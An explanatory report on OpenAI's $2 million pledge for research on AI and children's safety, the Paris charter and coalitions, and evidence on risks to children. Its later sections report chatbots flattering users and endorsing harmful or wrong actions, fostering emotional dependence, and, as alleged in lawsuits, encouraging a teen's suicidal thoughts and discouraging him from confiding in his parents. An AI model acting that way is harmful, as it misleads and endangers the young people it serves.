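# OpenAI's $2 Million Pledge for Research on AI and Children's Safety

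## What OpenAI pledged, and to whom

On 12 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had committed $2 million to research on AI and children. The money is for a scientific research network under the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (the children's coalition), which governments and United Nations agencies launched in July 2026. Earlier that week, at the Paris Peace Forum, OpenAI had signed the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children. The announcement, *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, has five short paragraphs and contains no research findings.

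The stated purpose of the pledge is "shared measurement work". OpenAI wants researchers to have common tools for measuring the risks and opportunities that AI brings to children. A measurement tool can be a questionnaire, a set of test prompts for a chatbot, a scheme for classifying conversations or a protocol for running a study. Such tools turn a question about AI and children into numbers that different researchers can compare. OpenAI also reports promises that research teams will keep control over their conclusions and that findings will be released even when they are negative or inconclusive.

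In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity, and it lists youth safety among its policy priorities. The company released ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that holds a conversation), in November 2022. ChatGPT uses generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. Chatbots of this kind compose each reply afresh, so two fourteen-year-olds who type the same question can get different answers. Researchers can't learn what every child saw by looking at it once themselves, as they can with a television program, which is one reason the subject needs its own measurement tools.

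The Paris Peace Forum has met every year since 2018 and brings together governments, international organizations, companies and charities. Paris Peace Forum (2026) had set its ninth edition for 10 and 11 November, while the French president's office, in *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), lists Emmanuel Macron as attending on 9 and 10 November. OpenAI gives no exact day for its signature. The pledge goes to the research network of a new children's coalition, whose Geneva launch is described in UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The coalition includes 18 states, along with UN agencies such as UNICEF and UNESCO, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). It is easily confused with the Forum's older, similarly named coalition on AI and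 children, which Paris Peace Forum (2025) announced with the organization everyone.ai in February 2025.

The children's coalition works from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which generally treats anyone under 18 as a child. Below, "teen" means someone aged 13 to 17, the range used in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), a separate $5 million program from September. Published figures often use other ranges. The Paris Peace Forum, for example, cites a finding that 13.1% of young Americans use generative AI for mental health advice, but that group is aged 12 to 21 and so includes many adults. OpenAI's announcement of the pledge refers to "children", "young people" and "youth" without giving ages. That wording would cover both a study of six-year-olds using a learning app and a study of seventeen-year-olds asking ChatGPT about a breakup.

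### The wording of the announcement

OpenAI first describes the money as a commitment "to support the scientific research network". Two paragraphs later, it says more narrowly that the contribution supports the development of tools that researchers can use. Taken together, the descriptions make the research network the recipient and tool-building its task, so the pledge should first produce tools. Studies that use those tools to answer questions such as whether heavy chatbot use makes teens lonelier would have to come later and may need other money. Some of the $2 million could pay for such studies, but OpenAI does not promise that.

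The two promises on independence appear in the paragraph about the charter, right after it mentions the charter's "safeguards" for its research program. OpenAI therefore seems to be describing terms that the charter sets for everyone rather than conditions on its own donation. The first promise covers only conclusions. The announcement does not specify who picks the research questions or whether researchers can see company data on how children use ChatGPT. It also gives no publisher or deadline for the second promise.

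The word "negative" is also ambiguous. To a statistician, a negative result is one where researchers looked for an effect and did not find it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reads the promise as also covering results that identify problems. OpenAI presumably means both. Publishing studies that found no effect keeps the literature from containing only striking effects, and publishing unwelcome findings matters because OpenAI sells the product under study.

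The longest of the announcement's five paragraphs is mostly about law. In it OpenAI repeats its support for legislation on youth and AI that includes age-appropriate safeguards by default, tools for parents, regular risk assessments and "meaningful accountability". It adds that it looks forward to working with European policymakers on the EU Kids Act, which is still being developed. OpenAI also presents the pledge as a continuation of its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), in which it called in June for global standards and an international institute on youth AI safety. The company filed both the announcement and the June call under "Global Affairs", but filed the September grants for teen research under "Safety". A web heading is limited evidence, but OpenAI did present the pledge as part of a policy position as well as research funding.

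### From a commitment to a finished study

A commitment is a funder's declaration that it will provide a stated sum for a stated purpose. Making one puts the funder's reputation at stake. Whether the funder is also legally bound depends on what it has signed and with whom, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no funding agreement. A funder can make a commitment before choosing researchers, settling terms or moving money. Three more stages must follow before there is a result that anyone can use.

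| Stage | What has happened by then | Public record for the $2 million, as of 14 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The funder has declared a sum and a purpose | OpenAI's announcement of 12 November |
| Grant awarded | A named team or institution has a right to a set amount for a set project | None found |
| Money paid | Funds have reached the recipient, often in installments | None found |
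| Study completed | Researchers have collected and analyzed their data and reported the result | None found |

The pledge belongs in the first row because OpenAI writes that it "pledges" the money under the headline and has "committed" it in the text. The past tense of "committed" refers to the promise, not to a payment. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that its contribution "supports" measurement work, which could suggest that the work is under way, but nothing else in the announcement describes a project that has started.

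With a research network, the second and third stages can each happen twice. OpenAI may pay a host institution, which then runs its own competition and pays the winning teams. The company could truthfully report the whole $2 million as paid before researchers had received any of it, so anyone following the pledge will need to ask about both transfers.

Some of OpenAI's other spending on youth safety appears further along. OpenAI lists the recipients and projects in its program for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. For instance, the Italian organization Telefono Azzurro has support for AzzurroChat, an AI-based mental health and wellbeing platform for teens, and a UN center for AI and robotics has support for teaching AI literacy to teachers and schools. Outsiders can ask these recipients what became of the money. For the $2 million pledge, only a network has been named so far. This is normal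 for a new commitment and isn't evidence of bad faith, but it would be wrong to say that OpenAI has funded a study of children and chatbots with this money.

### What the announcement leaves out

OpenAI gave no timetable for the research or period for data collection. It did not identify a population to study, name any research teams or explain how the network would divide the money. EconoTimes pointed out most of these gaps two days after the announcement.

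The size of the pledge is hard to judge without knowing how the money will be divided or over how long. Ten teams with equal shares would get $200,000 each, while a single team working for four years would have $500,000 a year. The smaller sum might pay for adapting and testing a questionnaire, but it would be hard to follow the same children for several years, in more than one country, on that amount. The lack of a specified study population matters as much, because a tool that works for teens who type fluently may be useless with children who cannot yet read. A questionnaire tested only on English speakers would also not give comparable numbers to the children's coalition, which has member states from all regions of the world.

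OpenAI also does not say who holds the funds, a gap that EconoTimes does not list. The holder could be a UN agency, a university, a foundation or OpenAI itself, paying out as projects win approval. The holder will probably have some say over which teams get money and when. If OpenAI kept the funds and released them project by project, it could keep its promise that teams control their own conclusions and still influence which teams were funded.

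Three smaller omissions affect how to count the money:

- OpenAI does not state whether the $2 million comes on top of the $5 million it committed in September for research on teens, or whether the two overlap. The separate announcements and separate purposes suggest that the pledge is new money.
- It gives no total budget for the research network and names no other donor, so the pledge could be most of the network's income or a small part of it.
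- It does not specify that the whole sum is cash. Technology companies sometimes count free use of their own products toward research support, and "$2 million" alone does not exclude that.

The charter may fill some of these gaps in the announcement. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), the charter's official French publication, has one annex on how the research program is organized and another on evaluation methods and the communication of results.

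The latest information about the pledge dates from 14 November 2026, when EconoTimes published an article that relies on OpenAI's own text and adds no new facts about the money. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which addresses a different child safety problem. It introduces a tool for detecting sexual abuse material and support for the investigators who pursue such cases. A grant award or a list of teams may have followed without much publicity, and either would move the pledge down the table above.

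### The charter and the Children First Declaration

The announcement's web address ends in the words "children first declaration", which is likely to mislead people who look it up. The text doesn't mention a declaration, and OpenAI writes there that it signed the charter.

The two documents are separate. The Paris Peace Forum launched the *Children First Declaration* (2026) on 10 November at a Child Summit during the conference. It is a broad statement on children's rights and the case for spending money early in life. Its opening points concern child deaths (almost five million children a year die before the age of five), hunger, displacement and the first thousand days of development. It mentions digital environments as one of many influences on childhood. The charter, which is specifically about AI, sets out principles for age-appropriate AI and a research program, and at least one AI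 company has signed it.

News coverage from the same day adds to the confusion. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries had signed a declaration on AI safety and children at the Forum. Because those signatories are states, a report that a government signed the declaration is not evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

It is unclear why the web address and the text differ. Web editors often set an address when they first draft a page, so this one may preserve a working title. OpenAI may also have endorsed the declaration, but it does not claim so in the announcement. OpenAI describes the research program and the safeguards for independence as part of the charter.

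## The coalition, the charter and the research network

OpenAI's money is for a research network inside the children's coalition, and the charter contains the terms for the network's research. The pledge is separate from OpenAI's membership in the older Paris coalition and from another text, on the safety of advanced AI, that OpenAI signed the day before the charter came out.

### The older coalition and the newer one

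The older group is now called iRAISE, short for International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every Child. The Paris Peace Forum announced it in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris, and leads it jointly with everyone.AI. The group is also called the Beneficial AI for Children coalition, after the "Call to Action" its founders based it on.

Companies have belonged to iRAISE from the start. The Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* lists seven as members, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face. It also lists nine governments (France, Denmark, Norway, Chile, Mexico, Senegal, Bulgaria, Togo and Iceland) and nearly twenty charities, foundations and research centers, such as Common Sense Media and the British children's charity NSPCC. UNICEF and UNESCO work closely with the group.

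iRAISE set out to write shared guidelines for AI products that children use and to build a network of experts who could advise on them. It also wanted scientific assessments of those products and long-term studies of how AI affects children's development. Research of the kind OpenAI has now pledged to support was therefore on the agenda 21 months earlier, with OpenAI already at the table. What the Forum's description of iRAISE lacks is a research budget.

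Governments and UN agencies lead the newer group, the children's coalition. UNICEF, France and Spain launched it in Geneva on 7 July 2026, during a UN meeting on AI governance, and France, Spain and Kenya chaired the event. According to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026), the coalition had four co-chairs by 22 September, when France, Spain, Kenya and Australia presented a roadmap with the support of 26 states and eight UN entities. Australia was not on the July membership lists.

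Those July lists differ slightly. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) names 17 countries, and the French Foreign Ministry names the same 17 plus Malta. UNICEF also counts 17 supporting states, but includes Sweden, which is on neither of the other lists, and adds the European Union. Sweden spoke in favor of the coalition at the launch, so UNICEF may have counted supporters while the others counted members. The founding UN bodies were UNICEF, UNESCO, the human rights office, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for communications technology), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Department of Global Communications.

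According to UN News's summary of the coalition's founding declaration, children hold rights of their own and should have a say in how companies design AI and how governments oversee it. Members treat this as a legal obligation because the Convention gives children a right to be heard. A study by the research network that asked only parents and teachers about chatbots would therefore fit poorly with the declaration.

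OpenAI's status in the children's coalition is less clear than its status in iRAISE. UN News includes technology companies among the participants without naming any, while the French Foreign Ministry lists only states and UN agencies. OpenAI writes that it signed the charter and will support the network "under" the coalition, which is not the same as joining. A company could sign the charter and pay for research without getting a vote on the coalition's work, and the research would probably be more independent if the company had no vote.

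The two groups are linked more by people and politics than by structure. Only France and Bulgaria appear on both the iRAISE list and the July lists of the newer coalition. Paris Peace Forum (2026) reported that in March 2026 the French minister Anne Le Hénanff called for scientific contributions to France's work on AI and children in the G7 group of large advanced economies. The Forum presented iRAISE as a "key facilitator" of that effort. France later described the Geneva coalition as building on the same G7 work. In June, the Forum said iRAISE's results would feed into its November conference, where companies were to sign the charter.

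iRAISE thus probably supplied some of the ideas and contacts behind the charter. But UNICEF, UN News and the French Foreign Ministry all described the Geneva launch without mentioning it, and OpenAI names only the children's coalition as the home of the network. There is no good reason to describe the $2 million as a donation to iRAISE.

### The Paris Call, the declaration and the charter

Three texts came out of the meetings in Paris on 9 and 10 November. None of them is a treaty or a law.

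| | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Children First Declaration | The charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November | 10 November | 10 November |
| Subject | Safety of the most advanced AI models | Children's rights, health and early development, with digital life as one topic among many | AI that is safe for children, and independent research on it |
| Signatories | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI | States, apparently dozens | AI companies: OpenAI confirms its own signature, and the Élysée expected Anthropic's |
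| Legal force | Political declaration | Political declaration | Voluntary commitment |

The Paris Call has the clearest list of signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the countries as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

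The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) concerns frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable AI systems at a given time. The first of its three main commitments is to a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The evaluations could test, for example, whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A model could pass every such test and still be unsuitable as a companion for a lonely twelve-year-old, so readers can infer little about OpenAI's commitments to children from its signature on the Call.

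The Children First Declaration is a text for governments that calls its ambition "country-led". It is largely about aligning public budgets, foreign aid and services to improve children's lives, and is also meant to influence the next round of the UN's development goals. It is probably the text that dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, signed at the Forum, although The National called that one an "AI safety declaration". The declaration reaffirms rights under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a treaty that already bound its ratifying states before November.

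The Élysée published the charter, the text that matters for the pledge, on the evening of 10 November under the name of the children's coalition. Its French title calls it a *charte d'engagement*, or charter of commitment. The English title, "Charter of Engagement", keeps the French word, which makes the charter sound more like a plan for talks.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, even if the promise was voluntary. This works best when the promise is specific. It is easy to check whether a company kept a promise to publish every result within a year, but people can easily disagree about whether its AI is suitable for children.

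So far, OpenAI is the only company that has itself said it signed the charter. Loupia (2026) wrote in *Chatbots, jouets connectés* on the morning of 10 November that OpenAI and Anthropic were both due to commit to it that day. The Élysée had also named the two in advance, using the word *notamment* ("in particular"), which suggests a longer list. Google belongs to iRAISE, but the Élysée did not name it. Meta is on neither the iRAISE list nor the Paris Call. Google and Meta both offer chatbots that teens use, so if they did not sign, there would be a large gap in any research that depends on signatories' cooperation.

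### The charter, part by part

The charter consists of a preamble, a set of common principles, a joint commitment to independent research, and two annexes. OpenAI has described some of the contents, and the Élysée briefed journalists on others a day before publication.

A preamble normally gives the reasons for an agreement and contains no duties, but it can matter later if signatories disagree about the purpose of a vague clause. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is the natural background for reading the charter, because the charter appeared in the name of the children's coalition.

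**Common principles.** These are principles for "safe, age-appropriate AI", in OpenAI's words. "Age-appropriate" goes further than blocking sexual or violent material. A chatbot that is suitable for a sixteen-year-old revising for an exam may be quite unsuitable for a seven-year-old who believes it is a friend. The principles that iRAISE adopted in 2025 give an idea of what OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted in a similar setting:

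- protecting children from harmful content and exploitation;
- putting the child's best interests first, with human oversight;
- fairness and equal access;
- design that takes account of differences between early childhood, adolescence and the later teens;
- clear explanations of how an AI system reaches its decisions about children;
- tools for families;
- collecting as little data about children as possible.

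Protecting children's privacy will sometimes conflict with research. A company that quickly deletes children's conversations protects their privacy but also destroys the record of what its chatbot told them. Researchers and companies can partly resolve this conflict, for instance by removing names or asking families to donate chat histories, but someone still has to decide whether privacy or research takes priority in a particular study.

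The charter's joint commitment to independent research is the part most relevant to the pledge. According to La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l’IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), the Élysée's briefing listed two measures: independent evaluations of generative AI systems on the market, and access to the data of the companies' models. OpenAI's announcement does not mention data access.

Access to "the data of their models" could mean several things, and they are useful for quite different research:

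- Access to the model itself lets a researcher send it thousands of test messages. That is enough to find out how ChatGPT replies to someone who claims to be thirteen and asks about crash diets.
- Usage records show what real children do. Only with these, or with data from the children themselves, can a researcher tell how many teens talk to a chatbot late at night, and for how long.
- Training data is the material from which the model learned. It could help explain why a chatbot handles the slang of Parisian teens better than that of teens in Nairobi.
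- Companies also run internal tests before they release a product. Sharing the results would let outsiders see which problems the company knew about.

A company could let researchers do no more than send test messages to its model and still truthfully say it had given them access. For commercial chatbots that would add little, since anyone with an account can already do this, though researchers might be allowed to send more messages and be told before the model changes. Sharing usage records would be a bigger concession, and those records are also the most sensitive, because children tell chatbots private things.

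**Annex 1: organization of the research program.** The title suggests that this annex covers how the coalition, researchers and companies divide the work.

**Annex 2: evaluation methods and communication of results.** "Evaluation" could mean testing AI products or judging research proposals. The briefing emphasizes independent evaluations of AI systems, which suggests the first meaning. If so, Annex 2 is the part most closely related to the $2 million, which is for tools to do such evaluations. "Communication of results" matches OpenAI's promise on publication. How well rules on publication protect researchers from a sponsor depends on details such as who may delay a paper.

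### Who runs the research network

Neither OpenAI nor the Élysée's briefing names a director, a steering committee or a host institution for the network. It sits under a coalition co-chaired by France, Spain, Kenya and Australia. In July, the coalition's members committed to sharing evidence and developing practical guidance, but neither UNICEF nor UN News mentioned a research network or a fund then. The network therefore seems to have taken shape between July and November, perhaps through the September roadmap.

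UNICEF calls the coalition a "platform for collaboration, knowledge sharing and implementation". Such platforms are often not legal entities. If this one is not, another institution must hold its bank account, employ its scientists and sign its grant agreements. UNICEF, UNESCO or a French public research body could do this, but none has announced that it will.

Suppose a university team in Kenya wants to build a test of whether chatbots flatter fourteen-year-olds more than adults. Someone must first decide that the network should study flattery. Reviewers then compare the proposal with others, and a committee picks the winners. An institution signs a contract with the university and sends the money. The team will probably need something from the companies, such as access to models through a research account, and someone at each company has to approve that. Finally, the team publishes its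 results.

A company can stay out of the choice of winners and still have influence at the beginning or near the end of this process. If it helps set the list of subjects, flattery might never appear on it. If it controls access, the team may win its grant and then wait eight months for an account. OpenAI's promise that research teams keep control over their conclusions covers the last step. The charter's safeguards may well cover the earlier ones too, and Annex 1 is the place to look for them. Four details there would settle most of the question:

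- who sets the research agenda, and whether signatories sit on that body;
- who reviews proposals, and whether reviewers must declare income from AI companies;
- which institution holds the money, and whether donors can attach it to particular projects;
- how quickly a company must answer a request for access, and who decides if it refuses.

Signatories seem to owe cooperation more than money. The Élysée's briefing mentions evaluations and access to data but no fee. OpenAI describes signing the charter and committing the $2 million as two acts in the same sentence, which suggests that a company could sign without giving money. La Télé's report mentions no other contribution. If the other signatories give nothing, OpenAI will be the network's main private funder at the start. Even small contributions from governments or OpenAI's competitors would reduce this dependence, because the network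 could then survive the loss of any one donor.

### The pre-certification that Macron announced

On the evening of 9 November, the day before the charter came out, the newspaper Les Echos published an interview with Macron online. He said that if some uses of AI put children at risk, they should be banned. French outlets put this line in their headlines, including Journal du Net in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He also said the companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification", with a study of each model before it reaches children.

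A pre-audit is an examination of a system before release. Pre-certification also requires an outside body to approve the system before children can use it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. The 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* asks for a similar form of precertification, in which companies must demonstrate that systems affecting children are safe before bringing them to market. The National reported that delegates at the Forum itself heard a similar demand, that children must never be exposed to untested AI models.

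The other descriptions of the charter are weaker than Macron's. The briefing that La Télé reported alongside his interview describes independent evaluations of systems *mis sur le marché*, "placed on the market", which most naturally means that researchers would examine products already on sale. Such an evaluation can reveal a problem and embarrass a company into fixing it, but children will have been using the product by then. OpenAI's summary of the charter doesn't mention approval before release, though a company that had just agreed to submit its models to outside certification would have had good reason to mention it. The legislation OpenAI says it wants in the same announcement doesn't include a license or certificate either.

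Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reports that the word "certification" does not appear in the charter, and that testing before release is left to the companies themselves, "when relevant" (*lorsque cela est pertinent*). Le Courrier de France describes itself as the first French newspaper produced entirely by an AI, and such an article can misquote or invent a passage. Although this one agrees with the more reliable accounts, its claims are best checked against the charter.

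If the quotation in Le Courrier de France is right, the wording differs greatly from pre-certification. Under pre-certification, an outside body would test a new voice assistant with children in mind and could stop its release. Under the quoted wording, the company would first decide whether a test for children was relevant, and if it ran one, it would choose the method and judge the result itself. Skipping the test would be reasonable for a tool that helps accountants with tax returns. But a company in a hurry could also decide that the test wasn't relevant for a general assistant that it officially offers to adults but that many teens use.

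Macron may not have been describing the charter's exact wording. He spoke in the future tense of companies accepting a "principle", and in the same interview he said France would push for European regulation and urge the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. The Élysée said the charter was meant to inform national and European lawmaking. On that reading, the charter is a first step, and certification would come later through law. A French expert commission has proposed evaluation before sale, in a report that reached Macron on the same day, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). Certification would also need an agreed way to measure whether an AI system is safe for a child of a given age, which does not yet exist. The tools OpenAI has pledged to fund could eventually become part of such a test.

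## Which risks and opportunities for children are at issue

Researchers testing whether AI is safe for children have to distinguish risk from harm. A harm is damage that a child has suffered, such as an injury or a lost friendship. A risk is the chance of harm, and it grows when the damage becomes more likely or more severe. An opportunity is the chance of a benefit, such as understanding fractions after a clear explanation. Researchers can often find a risk by sending test messages to a chatbot. To show a harm or a benefit, they need to know what happened to real children and what would have happened to them without the AI.

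A fifteen-year-old who has just changed schools might tell ChatGPT every evening about the classmates who bully him. The chatbot may benefit him by calming him down and helping him plan how to tell a teacher. It may also harm him if the evening chats replace his calls to an old friend until the friendship fades. Both can happen in the same month. If he had nobody to call, he gains some support without losing any human contact. His chat history could look much the same in all of these cases.

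Many teens are in roughly his position. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teens reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people. Nearly a third of teens also use chatbots daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). These figures measure use and are little evidence of how many of those teens are better or worse off.

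### Harmful content and advice

A chatbot can hurt a child most directly through what it writes. Developers train chatbots to refuse or redirect certain requests, but that training can fail when a teen mentions distress in passing, or when a conversation turns dangerous over several hours. A reply that contains no forbidden information can still do harm by agreeing with a bad idea. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user sycophancy.

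Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They collected 11,587 texts in which people ask for advice or describe something they have done or might do, and counted how often each model endorsed the action. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. One set of texts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

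Another set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions in 20 categories, including deception, irresponsibility and self-harm. The models endorsed 47% of these on average. A parent can't tell from that average how a chatbot handles self-harm, because a model could never endorse self-harm and still come close to 47% by endorsing lies and forged signatures. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o with newer models since then, so the percentages may not hold for today's ChatGPT.

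Tests focused on self-harm usually give a model messages at several levels of danger, and clinicians or trained raters grade the replies. A good reply withholds dangerous detail, takes the distress seriously and points to people who can help. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by giving a helpline number every time but still revealing dangerous detail. The best-known lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about this possibility.

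### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI has technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

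OpenAI rejects this account. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company replied that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, sought advice from several other sources and got around ChatGPT's safeguards by deceiving it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

Both sides could be right about the messages they cite. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and write something dangerous in between, and a measurement tool that only checked for the helpline would give it a perfect score. The chat logs can establish what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, but determining whether those messages caused his death is much harder and requires other evidence.

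The case is still pending. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge joined it with 11 other suits in February, a move the Raines opposed and OpenAI supported. In the latest known step, another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

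The other prominent case concerns Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had fallen victim to one of the service's chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The parties had 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask the court to reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court papers disclosed no terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The Garcia case ended without a trial or a finding on what caused Sewell's death.

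Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 more complaints against OpenAI in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, as does a proposed class action on behalf of a mother and her two children. Another of the 13 concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). When Florida sued in June, OpenAI said it had "industry-leading protections and policies" in place.

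Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because families sue after the worst outcomes and teens who got useful advice have no reason to sue. They are more useful for identifying which chatbot features to study. The states, for instance, argue that OpenAI uses sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent on it.

### Emotional dependence

A child is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when going without it becomes hard, or when it takes the place of other people. In their petition to the Superior Court of California, lawyers for several families suing OpenAI list the features they believe produce dependence: ChatGPT remembers personal details from earlier conversations, writes with human-like warmth, mirrors the user's feelings, prolongs conversations and is available at any hour. No friend can do all of that. Friends also get tired, disagree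 and have problems of their own, and dealing with those things is part of what teens learn from friendship.

This list comes from one side of a lawsuit, but France's expert commission on generative AI reached a similar view. Its report, which the Élysée published, describes flattery and human-like design as powerful ways to keep users engaged. It treats users' emotional attachment as a one-sided projection and warns of social isolation.

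Cheng and colleagues tested an early step in this process in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which most people would consider them in the wrong. Some then read a reply that took their side, while others read one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

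In the live chats, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at up to 62% and 28%. Participants still trusted the flattering replies more, rated them better and were more inclined to use the same model again. A company that trains its chatbot on what users like will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic, unless it deliberately tries to prevent this.

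A warm, human-like tone did not change how sure people were that they were right or how willing they were to make up, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. OpenAI's new rule that ChatGPT should not express personal feelings toward teens, which ABC7 San Francisco reported in August, may reduce teens' attachment to it, but on this evidence the rule probably won't stop a chatbot from persuading a girl that a quarrel with her sister is entirely her sister's fault.

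The participants' average age was 38. Teens might be more easily swayed because they have less practice at repairing friendships, or less easily because they are used to friends who contradict them, and we can't tell which from a sample of this age. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after a single session, whereas dependence would show up over weeks or months, as more hours with the chatbot and fewer with friends. Even a survey that finds heavy users to be lonelier doesn't prove that the chatbot made them so, because lonely teens may use chatbots most.

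### Loss of learning through delegation

Students learn mathematics largely by struggling with problems and correcting their mistakes. A student who gets the answers from a chatbot skips that work. The homework may look better than before, and the lost learning shows only when the student has to work without the chatbot.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams that they took without it. A version that guided students like a tutor avoided this harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the way a developer sets up a chatbot can determine whether it harms students' learning.

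*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a related experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee. All of them practiced on the same math software, and a randomly selected group also had help from an AI. The students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of those correctly. Their slower pace suggests that they weren't using the AI mainly to get through the exercises faster.

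The French commission considers the risk of delegation well documented and especially high for minors. It also says that the educational benefits depend on how developers design the tools and how schools use them, which fits the experiments. Teachers would learn more by asking whether a tool gives out answers and whether students will later have to work without it than by asking whether "AI harms learning."

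### Sexual abuse and fake sexual images

Generative AI can turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a fake sexual image. This takes little skill and no contact with the child, and the person who does it may be a classmate. If the image circulates at school, the child is humiliated even when everybody knows it is fake. An offender can also use the image to extort money or real images. Offenders also produce abuse images of children who don't exist. These add to the work of investigators, who must find out whether a picture shows a real child in need of rescue.

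Unlike the other risks, fake nude images can affect a child who has never used AI. A questionnaire only about teens' own chatbot use would miss a girl whose classmate made such an image of her from a class photo.

The French commission describes an unprecedented explosion in synthetic child abuse material, and identifies women and girls as the main victims of fake sexual images made without consent. Researchers can't study this risk the way they study tutoring or flattery, because a trial that exposed children to it would be unethical. In many countries, producing such an image is a crime even for a researcher testing a model's safeguards. Researchers therefore depend largely on reports to police and hotlines and on surveys of young people. Reports can rise because there is more abuse or because more people report it, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

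The case for acting does not depend on an exact count. Researchers have to weigh benefits against harms when they study delegation or emotional support, but fake sexual images of children have no benefit. The useful questions are how common these images are and which safeguards prevent them. Four days after the pledge, OpenAI announced a detection tool meant for this problem.

### What AI tutors have achieved

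The best evidence of benefits comes from schools, where researchers can assign classes at random and use existing tests. Two large trials from 2026 gave quite different results.

The larger gain was in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the math classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads students toward an answer with questions. For eight weeks, teachers in those classes built half of their math lessons around it, introducing the topic, having students work with Gemini in pairs and then leading a discussion. The other classes continued as usual.

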